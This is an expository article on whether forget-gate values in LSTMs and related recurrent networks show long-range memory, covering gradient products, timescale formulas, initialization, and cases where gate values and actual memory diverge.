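# Gate activations as evidence of long-range memory in recurrent networks

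## Recurrent networks, gates and what it means to use long-range context

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Some recurrent networks, most notably the long short-term memory (LSTM), control that state with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. It sets how much old content stays, how much new content enters or how much of the result the rest of the network receives. Because one of these gates multiplies the old memory directly, researchers have recorded gate values in trained networks and taken values near 1 as a sign of long memory. How far that inference holds depends on the architecture and on what "long memory" means.

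Suppose a network has to predict the next character of a text. At step $t$ it receives the current character as a list of numbers $x_t$, together with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ that it produced one step earlier. The simplest design combines them like this:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_x$ and $W_h$ and the offset $b$. The function tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can process a text of any length. A final layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for each possible next character. Earlier characters can affect this prediction only through the state $h_t$, which has a fixed size, so whatever character 1 contributes to the prediction at step 201 has to survive 200 updates of that state.

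Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce recurrent networks by describing language as a stream of events in time. Most current language models are transformers, which compare positions in the text with each other directly. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, notes that the computation required by the standard method grows with the square of the sequence length. Recurrence has therefore stayed in use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) groups classical recurrent networks with linear attention and state space models, all of which compress the history into an evolving state and so can process endless streams with bounded storage.

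### The vanishing gradient

Training follows the gradient, that is, the derivative of the prediction error with respect to each weight. If better storage at step 1 would have prevented a mistake at step 201, the error signal has to travel back through every step in between. For a single step, the Jacobian (the table of derivatives of each new state value with respect to each old one) gives the effect of a small change. For many steps the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians together:

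$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) follow Hochreiter's 1991 analysis to show how such a product shrinks or grows. Along any one path through the network, each step multiplies the signal by the slope of the squashing function times a weight. The logistic function, the conventional choice at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 unless the weight exceeds 4 in absolute value. With a weight of 2, at most half the signal survives each step, and less than a millionth is left after 20 steps. Factors above 1 make the signal explode instead. Capping the gradient limits an explosion but, as Fan points out, doesn't restore a signal that has already faded.

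This is mainly an obstacle to learning, since the network learns short-range patterns because only they produce a usable signal. The same product also measures how a small change to the state at step $k$ affects the state at step $t$. When the product is close to zero, the change has almost no effect.

### The LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a unit that copies its own value forward. Its connection to itself has a fixed weight of 1 and no squashing function, so the factor at each step is exactly 1. They called this the constant error carrousel. It works badly on its own because the same input weight has to let in content worth storing and then protect it from later inputs, so training pushes the weight in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has the same problem because it has to pass on the stored value at some moments and block it at others. Gates remove these conflicts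 by letting access to the unit vary with the context.

In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give, the LSTM keeps a cell state $c$, its internal memory, beside the hidden state $h$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The candidate $g_t$, between −1 and 1, is the new content that can be added to the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state, so the cell keeps its value when the gate is near 1 and drops it when the gate is near 0. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate goes into the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. Only the hidden state goes to the rest of the network and feeds back at the next step. Each gate has its own weights and depends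 on the current input and the previous hidden state. The logistic function produces the gate's value, so a gate can come very close to 0 or 1 (a saturated gate) without reaching either.

For example, suppose a cell holds 0.8, with $f = 0.95$, $i = 0.1$ and $g = -0.5$. The new cell state is 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71, so the memory is nearly intact. If the output gate is 0.02, the hidden state is about 0.01, and at that step the rest of the network receives almost nothing of what the cell holds.

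The 1997 design had no forget gate, so the cell state always carried over with a factor of 1. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the gate in *Learning to Forget* (2000) because the cell state could grow indefinitely on a continuous stream with no marked points for resetting it, until the network broke down.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liu, Xu and Song, 2025) describes it as having gates but no separate memory cell, and as exposing its whole state at every step.

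### Long-range dependencies in data

A long-range dependency belongs to the data. It exists wherever an element far back in a sequence helps to predict the present one, even for someone who already knows everything in between. Take a text with round and square brackets. A square bracket opened 200 characters ago, every bracket since then has closed again, and the next character is going to be a closing bracket. It has to be a square one, and the 199 characters in between do not settle that. (Unless, say, the writer puts only dates in square brackets, in which case the nearer text gives the answer away and the dependency is weaker than it looks.)

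Long-range dependencies in data can be measured without training a recurrent network. In *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music*, Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui (2019) used a definition from time series statistics, under which a series has long memory if the covariance between values $k$ steps apart falls off roughly like $k^{-(1-2d)}$, with $d$ between 0 and ½. For a pure power law with $d = 0.25$, the covariance at a distance of 200 is still about 7% of its value at distance 1. In a short-memory series that loses a tenth of its correlation per step, it is less than a billionth. They found long memory, often strong, in real language and music. By the same measure, several kinds of recurrent network that they trained to benchmark performance on a language dataset did not adequately reproduce it.

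In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) cut passages of text in half and estimated how much information the first half carries about the second, using the language model LLaMA 3.1 405B to approximate the text's true probabilities. The shared information grew as a power of the passage's length, across thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the dependence between two single tokens shrinks as they move apart. The bracket example gives some sense of how both can be true. Most pairs of characters 200 places apart are unrelated, so the few related pairs have little effect on an average over all pairs.

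### Capacity, retention, use and benefit

Given a dependency in the data, one might make four different claims about a network, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

A network has the *capacity* to carry "square, not round" for 200 characters if some setting of its weights would preserve that information. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proves that LSTMs can generate bracket sequences with any fixed number of bracket types and a fixed limit on how many brackets are open at once. What the state must hold depends on the depth of nesting, while the distance between two matching brackets only determines how long the state must hold it. *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (2020) proves that neither type of network has long memory in the statistical sense. The two results are compatible because the statistical definition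 concerns how influence fades as distance grows without limit, while 200 characters is a fixed distance. Even an exponential fade can be slow enough to leave a value nearly intact over that distance.

A network also may not learn everything it has the capacity to do. Fan trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on sequences containing two informative symbols among irrelevant ones, where the correct label depended on the relation between the two. When both symbols always came far from the end, all three kinds of network failed as the sequences grew longer. After Fan added a small fraction of easy examples, with the informative symbols near the end, the gated networks learned the long-range task too, but the simple ones still did not. The gated architectures had the same capacity in both runs, so the difference came from the training data. The data mattered because gates have to learn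 when to keep information and when to write it, and they learn this from the same fading signal.

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, try to measure this gap. For attention and for recurrences that are linear in their state, they build a matrix of the effects of each past input on each future output and compute its rank. In a fixed linear system, the rank is the smallest number of state values that could produce those effects. In systems whose coefficients depend on the input, it is a lower bound on that number. In both cases, one can compare the rank with the state size that the architecture provides. A high rank is weak evidence of long range, however, because the state may be fully occupied with the last twenty characters.

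*Retention* means that a particular trained network, reading a particular text, still carries information about an earlier input in its state. For example, 200 characters after a bracket opens, the state still differs according to the type of bracket. Researchers usually test for this by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to recover the bracket type from the state. Sometimes retention is visible in a single cell. Karpathy and colleagues found one that tracked a quotation for about 230 characters.

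A successful probe does not show that the network *uses* the information the probe found. The network uses distant information if that information changes the output. To test this in the example, one would replace the opening square bracket with a round one, leave the other characters alone, and see whether the probability of a closing square bracket drops. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing and reports mixed results. One group intervened on a language model's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Another removed properties such as parts of speech from the representation and concluded that probes do not always do so. Such removals need a control, since deleting anything from a state may disturb the output. *Response-Relevant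 Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the control that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021, which deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions from the representation.

*Benefit* is the claim that the network predicts better because it has the distant information. A network can use that information without benefiting from it, for example by shifting its probabilities the wrong way in response to an old bracket. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues ran a test close to the bracket example. They trained LSTMs on the source code of the Linux kernel and compared the probability of each closing brace with that from a 20-gram model, which predicts from only the last 20 characters. When the opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the 20-gram model stayed roughly constant at its baseline, while the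 LSTM had a clear advantage up to about 60 characters, which then slowly declined.

This is decent evidence that the LSTM benefited from text more than 20 characters back. If it were simply better at modeling braces, it should have done clearly better at short distances too. The evidence that it used the opening brace itself is weaker, because indentation or some other regularity 40 characters back might predict a closing brace just as well. Comparing two different models also doesn't isolate the effect of one piece of context, as removing that piece from the same model's input would.

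A network that processes its input in one direction can benefit from distant input only if it uses that input, use it only if it retains information about it, and retain that information only if it has the capacity to do so. The reverse implications do not hold. A forget gate near 1 is evidence about retention in one cell, so a further argument is needed to show that the network uses or benefits from distant input.

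### The question in multidimensional networks

The difficulty is greater in networks that scan images. In *Cells in Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Leifert, Strauß and colleagues (2016) worked on transcribing handwriting with multidimensional LSTMs, which move over a grid and have one forget gate per dimension. They wrote that in networks with more than one such layer, it is "hard to measure if and how much long term dependencies are ...", and also hard to tell whether such dependencies help at all.

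Leifert and colleagues' theorems concern what a cell can do. One property they define requires that, for any starting point and any later endpoint, some gate values let a cell preserve an input almost perfectly between the two and keep out nearly everything else. They prove that the multidimensional LSTM has this property. But the proof is about gate values that could occur in a single cell, and they call good behaviour in the cell a necessary condition for long-range memory in the whole system.

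Leifert and colleagues knew that earlier experimenters had recorded gates and cell states in one-dimensional LSTMs and observed the cells learning when to forget. They might have learned more from similar recordings of multidimensional LSTMs, but they found no such experiments and did not attempt any. They compared cell designs by how many transcription errors the networks made.

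## What gate values imply about memory in a single layer

### The product of forget gates

In a single LSTM layer, a small change in a cell's value at step $k$ can affect its value at a later step $t$ through a series of updates, each of the form $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$. In one update, a change in $c_{t-1}$ reaches $c_t$ directly, multiplied by $f_t$. It also reaches $c_t$ indirectly, because $c_{t-1}$ affects the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which feeds into the next gates and the next candidate.

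The usual derivation ignores the detour. Leifert and colleagues define the *truncated gradient* as the exact gradient with one change: wherever the previous hidden state enters a gate or the candidate, the derivative counts as zero. The gates and the candidate then behave like given numbers, the derivative for one step is just $f_t$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_k} = f_{k+1} \cdot f_{k+2} \cdots f_t$$

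The product of the forget gates from step $k+1$ to step $t$ is the retention weight, the fraction of a value stored at step $k$ that survives to step $t$ through the cell state alone. With forget gates of 0.9, 1 and 0.5 on three successive steps, 45% survives. Because no gate exceeds 1, the product can't rise again once it has fallen, and a single gate near 0 brings it near 0.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the truncation in 1997 as a training method. They cut the gradient at these points to keep the error flowing back through a cell constant, and they said the cut did not harm error flow over long distances. Leifert and colleagues use the truncated gradient in their proofs, but they trained their networks with the full gradient because it worked much better. The paths that truncation removes are therefore useful, at least in training.

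### The cell state as a weighted sum

The forget gates determine how much of a stored value remains, but not how much the cell stored in the first place. Both quantities appear if one substitutes the update rule into itself repeatedly, starting from an empty cell:

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, g_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = i_j \cdot f_{j+1} \cdots f_t$$

Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, use the weighted-sum form to compare LSTMs with attention, which also computes weighted sums over a sequence. Each LSTM cell has its own set of weights, and the weight on any content can only fall after the cell writes it. Attention can give an early word a low weight at one step and a higher weight later.

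The formula is exact, and it shows two ways in which a run of forget gates near 1 can be misleading. First, if the input gate was at 0.01 when an opening bracket arrived, 200 steps with the forget gate at 1 preserve a weight of only 0.01. Second, if the input gate stays open, later content is added to the same cell. For example, if the forget gate stays at 1, the input gate stays at 0.5, and the candidates are +1 or −1 at random, then after 100 steps the item of interest still contributes 0.5, but the other additions typically sum to about 5 in one direction or the other, so the item can't be read from the cell even though its retention weight is 1.

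The weights apply to the candidates $g_j$, each of which depends on the hidden state as well as on input $j$, and so may contain information from much earlier. A large $w_{t,j}$ therefore means that much of what the cell wrote at step $j$ remains, which is not quite the same as remembering input $j$.

Levy and colleagues tested how much that dependence matters by replacing the candidate with a linear function of the current input. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) improved from 83.9 to 80.5 in a medium-sized model and from 78.8 to 76.0 in a large one. When they instead removed the gates and the memory cell, perplexity rose to 140.9 and 126.1. Question answering, parsing and translation showed the same pattern, with little or no loss from simplifying the candidate. The result is stronger because they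 kept settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the full LSTM. A network can therefore do without the hidden state in its candidates on these tasks, but a standard LSTM trained with that connection may still use it. Even in the simplified version, the gates depended on the hidden state.

### From a gate value to a timescale

If the forget gate stays at a constant value $f$, the retention weight after $n$ steps is $f^n$, which equals $e^{n \log f}$ with the natural logarithm. It shrinks by a factor of $e$ every

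$$T = -\frac{1}{\log f}$$

steps. A gate of 0.5 gives a timescale of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5 and 0.99 gives 99.5. About 37% of the value remains after one timescale, so $T$ doesn't mark the point where memory ends. At $f = 0.99$, half is left after 69 steps and 13% after 200. To keep 90% of a value for 200 steps, a constant gate would have to be about 0.9995.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, reached nearly the same quantity from a different starting point. They asked what a recurrent network needs in order to cope when its input slows down. Written in continuous time, a simple recurrent network has a state that moves toward a new value and decays at rate 1. If a new character arrives only every ten steps, both processes should run at a tenth of the speed. Translated back into discrete steps, with $\alpha$ for the speed, the update becomes

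$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

This is a *leaky* unit, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step. If the speed of the data varies, $\alpha$ has to vary too, and it becomes a gate that the network computes from its input. The forget gate then corresponds to $1-\alpha$ and the input gate to $\alpha$. Tallec and Ollivier give the forgetting time as $1/\alpha$, or $1/(1-f)$ in terms of the forget gate. For $f = 0.99$ this gives 100 steps, compared with 99.5 from the logarithmic formula. The relative difference is larger for low gate values (2 steps compared with 1.4 at $f = 0.5$) because $1/(1-f)$ comes from continuous time.

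*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) derives the logarithmic version for LSTMs. The derivation assumes that the input is zero after some step and that the hidden state does not affect the forget gate or the candidate. The forget gate then depends only on its bias $b_f$, the constant that the network adds before applying the logistic function, so $T = 1/\log(1 + e^{-b_f})$.

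No working network meets these conditions, but Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, showed that one of them, the absence of input, can be dropped if we measure how a small change in the old state affects the new one instead of how the state itself decays. For a leaky unit, this effect follows the same exponential even while inputs keep arriving. For a gated unit, it is again the product of the forget gates. Both results still require neglecting the feedback through the hidden state.

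In some systems, the timescale has a plain physical meaning. Hirschi (2026), in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, studied the moisture of dead wood and other wildfire fuels, which drifts toward a level set by the weather. In the simplest model, the next hour's moisture is a fraction $a$ of the present moisture plus $1-a$ times that level, which is the same update as in a cell with a constant forget gate. Fuels with a response time of 10 hours have $a \approx 0.905$, and those with 1,000 hours have $a \approx 0.999$. Hirschi proved that an LSTM can approximate such systems to any accuracy and that changing specific parameters then speeds up or slows down the LSTM. When applied to an LSTM trained on 10-hour fuels, this method predicted moisture in 1-, 100- and 1,000-hour fuels about as accurately as established ways of adapting a network, while changing far fewer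 parameters.

The link between bias and timescale can also guide how a network is initialized. Tallec and Ollivier's *chrono initialization* sets each forget gate's bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and $T_{\max} - 1$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest dependency expected, and gives the input gate the opposite bias. A bias of log 99, about 4.6, puts the forget gate near 0.99 and the input gate near 0.01. The common default bias of 1 puts the forget gate at 0.73, a timescale of about 3 steps. In their tests, networks with chrono initialization learned far better than those with the standard initialization on most artificial tasks with long delays, such as copying symbols after 2,000 steps, but the gains on real text were slight or absent.

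Chrono initialization remains in use. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) applied it to an LSTM with only a forget gate, and *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it as popular. The 2026 paper also shows that the correspondence is exact when there is no input and the hidden state is zero. Each gate then equals the logistic function of its bias, and the forget and input gates sum to 1. The gates move away from these values once the network reads real data.

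A constant gate produces exponential decay, whereas dependencies in natural language fade more like a power of distance. Mahto and colleagues showed that the average retention weight in a layer falls approximately as a power of distance if the cells' timescales follow an inverse gamma distribution, in which most are short and a few very long. With a finite number of cells, the decay becomes exponential again beyond the longest timescale in the layer. This is consistent with the proof that LSTMs lack long memory in the statistical sense.

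### Why the average gate misleads

Gates in a trained network change from step to step, so anyone who wants one timescale per cell has to summarize them. Mahto and colleagues took the ordinary mean of a cell's forget gate over all steps of a set of test sequences and put it into the formula, $-1/\log \bar f$, to estimate timescales in language models. But retention depends on a product, and the mean of some numbers does not determine their product. Four gates with simple patterns over 100 steps make this concrete:

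| Forget gate over 100 steps | Mean | Timescale from the mean | Share surviving the first 50 steps | Share surviving all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.5 | 1.4 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 for 50 steps, then 0 for 50 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.99 throughout | 0.99 | 99.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 throughout, except 0 at step 75 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 100% | 0 |

The first two gates have the same mean, but only the second holds a value intact for 50 steps. The last two share a timescale of 99.5 steps, but nothing stored before the reset at step 75 survives it. Such resets are normal, and Gers and colleagues added the forget gate to make them possible.

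*Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ohno, Kanai and Ida, 2022) uses the geometric mean instead, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ gates. Raising it to the $n$-th power gives the exact retention weight over the whole stretch. Averaging $-\log f$ over the steps and taking the reciprocal gives the same timescale. The ordinary mean is larger than the geometric mean unless the gate is constant, so it overstates the timescale over the full stretch. The error is negligible for a gate that varies little. For example, a gate that alternates between 0.98 and 1 has a timescale of 99.0 steps by the geometric mean and 99.5 by the ordinary mean.

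Even the geometric mean does not show when the loss happens. If the reset in the last row goes down to 0.01 instead of 0, the geometric mean gives a timescale of about 22 steps. But neither a value stored before the reset nor one stored just after it fades gradually over 22 steps, because the first loses 99% in one step and the second survives to the end undiminished. How much of a value remains depends on the product of the gate values between the step at which the cell stores it and the step at which the network uses it.

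Averaging over cells is similarly misleading. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) inferred the timescale of each unit in trained networks from how the strength of the training signal changes with distance. Most LSTM units had timescales of about 2 steps, but a few had much longer ones. With 25,600 training sequences, the signal was still distinguishable from noise at every distance tested, up to 768 steps. The typical unit's timescale would have wrongly suggested that the network could reach back only a few steps.

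### What the product leaves out

Everything so far neglects the detour through the hidden state. In a network with a single cell, the full derivative for one step is

$$\frac{dc_t}{dc_{t-1}} = f_t + \big[\,c_{t-1} f_t(1-f_t)\,u_f + i_t(1-g_t^2)\,u_g + g_t i_t(1-i_t)\,u_i\,\big]\; o_{t-1}(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1})$$

where $u_f$, $u_g$ and $u_i$ are the weights from the hidden state to the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate. Livi derives the same terms as matrices for a whole layer. The factor after the brackets measures how much a change in the old cell state shows up in the hidden state. The brackets contain the three ways back into the cell: the hidden state can change how much the cell keeps, what it writes, and how much of that it writes.

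Suppose the cell holds 0.8, with $f = 0.95$, $i = 0.1$ and $g = -0.5$, and the output gate was at 0.9 one step earlier. If the recurrent weights into $f$, $i$ and $g$ are all 2, the path through the hidden state adds 0.07 to the derivative of the new cell state with respect to the previous one. The derivative is then 1.02, so a small change in the cell grows. If the weights are all −2, the derivative is 0.88, and a small change would shrink to a quarter of its size after 11 steps if nothing else changed. The forget gate is 0.95 in both cases. If the output gate had been at 0.02, the path through the hidden state would have changed the derivative by less than 0.002 in either case.

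Over several steps, the hidden state also affects the next hidden state through the next output gate. Multiplying the formula above by itself misses this path, so an exact calculation has to multiply Jacobians that cover the cell state and the hidden state together. In a layer with hundreds of cells, each cell's output also reaches the gates and candidates of all the others. Information can leave one cell, be stored in another and return, or keep circulating through the hidden state while every forget gate is low.

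Livi groups these paths by their number of detours. With no detour, the signal stays in the cell until the last step and then appears in the hidden state, where its strength is the product of the forget gates times $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$. The second factor can be tiny even when the output gate is open. For a cell state of 3, it is at most 0.01, because tanh is almost flat there. Livi's correction adds only the paths with exactly one detour by which a cell affects itself. It discards exchanges between different cells because they don't belong to any one cell's timescale.

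The product of forget gates is most accurate for a cell that is holding on to something, with a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0, because all three terms in the brackets are then small. They must be small compared with $1-f$, however, and that is a stricter condition than it sounds. A leaky unit with a weight $u$ to itself has the derivative

$$\frac{dh_t}{dh_{t-1}} = 1 - \alpha + \alpha u d = 1 - \alpha(1 - ud)$$

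where $d$ is the slope of tanh at that step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the leak alone suggests a timescale of 9.5 steps. If $ud = 0.9$, the derivative is 0.99 and the timescale is 99.5. Making $\alpha$ smaller doesn't remove the discrepancy, since the leak and the feedback shrink together. Whether the gate gives the right timescale depends on the recurrent weights, which a record of gate values does not contain.

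Ohno and Kumagai looked for the effect of those weights in actual networks. They used LSTMs that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel (784 steps) or human movements from sensor data (128 steps), and a leaky network on the movement task. Before and after training, they measured how the gradient of the error with respect to each input changed with distance from the end of the sequence. At initialization, the gradient decayed exponentially in every case, as the theory predicts. After training, the decay was no longer exponential, and they concluded that the recurrent weights had a non-negligible effect.

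This conclusion is less secure for the LSTMs, because forget gates that vary over time would also break the exponential pattern, even if the hidden state contributed nothing. The leaky network is better evidence because its $\alpha$ is the same at every step, which rules out a varying gate as the explanation. The gradient with respect to an input also depends on how strongly the network initially responds to that input, which could distort the curve somewhat. These results suggest that the timescale formula describes freshly initialized networks well but needs to be checked for a trained network.

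### Why values very near 1 are hard to learn

A timescale of 1,000 steps requires a forget gate of about 0.999, and training reaches such values slowly. The gate is $f = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid and $z$ is the weighted sum of the gate's inputs. The slope of the sigmoid is $f(1-f)$, which is about 0.01 at $f = 0.99$ and 0.001 at $f = 0.999$. Training adjusts $z$, so a small slope shrinks both the gradient that reaches $z$ and the effect that a change in $z$ has on the gate.

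Ohno, Kanai and Ida analyzed a simplified problem in which a single constant gate has to learn to preserve a value over a given number of steps. When the gate value $f$ is near 1, it changes during training at a rate proportional to $(1-f)^2$. $1-f$ therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to training time, so learning a timescale ten times as long takes about ten times as much training.

One might expect a function that flattens out more gently than the sigmoid to help. They proved the opposite. A function that approaches 1 faster has a smaller slope at a given large $z$, but it needs a much smaller $z$ to produce a given gate value, and at that gate value its slope is larger. Their *fast gate* is

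$$f = \sigma(\sinh z), \qquad \sinh z = \frac{e^z - e^{-z}}{2}$$

Around $z = 0$, the fast gate behaves like the ordinary sigmoid gate. The sigmoid outputs 0.99 at $z = 4.6$, while the fast gate reaches it at $z = 2.2$, with a slope 4.7 times the sigmoid's at that output. The slope scales both the training update to $z$ and the resulting change in the gate's output, so the fast gate moves about 22 times as fast at that point. In the long run, its speed advantage over the sigmoid grows only as the square of a logarithm.

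In their experiments, an LSTM with the fast gate learned faster than LSTMs with other gate functions on two tasks, adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 5,000 and copying symbols after a delay of 500 steps. A gate that flattened out more gently than the sigmoid failed completely, consistent with the analysis. The gains on ordinary data were small. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the network read pixel by pixel, and perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 60.2 to 60.1.

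The slow learning also makes recorded gate values harder to interpret. A network may lack gates near 1 because such values are hard to reach, even where longer memory would have helped. A gate near 1 may also be left over from the start of training. When Ohno, Kanai and Ida used chrono initialization to spread timescales evenly between 1 and 5,000 steps on the adding task, the timescales, computed from the biases, did not change during training. Starting with long timescales also did not guarantee better predictions. On the CIFAR-10 task, the LSTM with chrono initialization reached 60.4%, almost nine points below the same network with the default bias of 1.

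## Cases where gate values and actual memory come apart

### Memory with a closed forget gate

The path through the hidden state, which the product of forget gates leaves out, can hold information by itself. Take an LSTM with a single cell, and let large biases keep the forget gate at 0 and the input and output gates at 1. (Values of 0.01 and 0.99 would do as well.) Let the hidden state feed back into the candidate with a weight of 3, and nowhere else. The cell now discards its entire content at every step, so $c_t = g_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ and

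$$h_t = \tanh(\tanh(3h_{t-1}))$$

Starting from 0.1, the hidden state goes to 0.28, 0.60, 0.74 and then 0.75, where it stays. Starting from −0.1, it goes to −0.75. The unit is a latch that holds one bit, the sign of $h$, for as long as nothing disturbs it. If a square bracket pushes the unit to the positive value and a round bracket pushes it to the negative one, the two states still differ 200 characters later, even though the retention weight drops to 0 after one step. To flip the latch in one step, an opposing input has to shift the candidate's weighted sum by more than about 2.3. An opposing input that shifts the sum by less than 0.9 never flips it, however long it lasts.

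The full one-step derivative doesn't reveal this memory either. At ±0.75 it is about 0.06, so after ten steps a small change shrinks to less than $10^{-12}$ of its original size. The latch is reliable because it removes small changes, but swapping the bracket type is a large change and its effect persists. Removing small changes also makes latches hard to learn, since training depends on the effects of such changes. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described this in 1994 as a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and latching on to information for long periods.

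In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) built a latch into a recurrent cell by giving it two stable states, using only connections from each unit to itself. They reported much better results on time series that require very long memory. Ordinary training can produce something similar across many units. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes networks that, after training on working-memory tasks, encode earlier inputs by which of several stable states they occupy.

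### Open forget gates without useful memory

Suppose a cell's forget gate stays at 1 for the 200 characters after an opening bracket. Four constructions show that the network can still fail to carry the bracket type, even though it could do so with different weights.

If the input gate was at 0 when the bracket arrived and has stayed there, the cell has perfectly preserved its initial value of 0, but it retains no information about the bracket's type because its state is the same after either type. It also retains none if the input gate was open but the candidate was the same for both types. Chrono initialization makes the first case likely in any cell that training barely changes, because it pairs a forget gate near 1 with an input gate near 0.

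Next, suppose the cell stores 0.8 for a square bracket and −0.8 for a round one, but every weight applied to this cell's part of the hidden state is zero. A probe of the cell state would recover the bracket type, so the cell retains the information. But the network doesn't use this stored value, because swapping the bracket can't change the output through this cell. An output gate at 0 has the same effect while it stays at 0, but it might open just before the prediction.

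A network may also read the stored value and gain nothing from it. In a text whose writer puts only dates in square brackets, a date just before the closing bracket already settles the type. The network might combine the date with the stored value, in which case swapping the opening bracket would shift its probabilities and use would hold. But a network that saw only the last 20 characters could predict equally well, so benefit fails. (Deleting the stored value from the trained network might still do damage, if the output weights have come to rely on it.)

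Finally, two cells can cancel each other's effects. Suppose both store 0.8 for a square bracket and −0.8 for a round one, with both output gates at 1, and the output layer reads them with weights of 2 and −2. After the tanh, their contributions are 1.33 and −1.33, or the reverse, so they always sum to zero. If their other outgoing weights are also opposite, both cells store the bracket type but it has no effect on the rest of the network. Yet disabling either cell alone would change the output. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation would still make a single cell look more influential than the pair is.

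### Memory in the joint state of many units

Between the latch and the ordinary memory cell lies a case in which several leaky cells hold a value together. *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* includes a calculation for an LSTM with constant gates and no squashing functions. In each step, the old cell states are multiplied by the matrix

$$D_f + D_i W D_o$$

where $D_f$, $D_i$ and $D_o$ contain the gate values on their diagonals and $W$ contains the weights from the hidden state to the candidates. Take two cells with forget gates at 0.5 and input and output gates at 1, and let each feed the other with a weight of 0.49. The matrix is then

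$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of the two cell states keeps 99% of its value per step and their difference keeps 1%, because the matrix's eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. The timescale estimated from each cell's forget gate is 1.4 steps, but the sum has a timescale of 99.5 steps. In such a network, a timescale describes a particular combination of cells, or a direction in the joint state.

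In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for such directions in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, another gated design and simple recurrent networks without gates on three datasets, then searched each network for approximate fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero.

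In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 such points, which lay roughly along a curve. Words like "amazing" pushed the state toward one end, words like "horrible" pushed it toward the other, and neutral words had little effect, so the position along the curve was a running tally of the evidence. Such a curve is a *line attractor*, meaning that the state returns to the curve if pushed off it and otherwise stays where it is.

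To measure how long the tally lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the Jacobian at each fixed point and converted its eigenvalues into timescales with the same logarithmic formula as for a constant gate. The slowest direction had a timescale of around 1,000 tokens, and the next two had timescales of around 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so 84% of the first word's effect would survive to the end of an average review at a timescale of 1,000 tokens, compared with 17% at 100. The slowest direction ran along the curve, which pointed in the same direction as the weights that produce the classification. This is better evidence that the network uses the tally than a successful probe would be, because the connection to the output is part of the network itself.

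The 1,000-token figure is less reliable than the curve because it describes small deviations near a fixed point with no input. On real reviews, the linear approximation was off by about 10% in a single step, and the errors accumulated so much that a fully linearized LSTM classified far worse than the original. The tally is also a simple kind of memory, since it ignores word order. On Yelp, the LSTM reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that uses only which words occur. On IMDB film reviews, the LSTM reached 86.9%, below that classifier's 88.5%.

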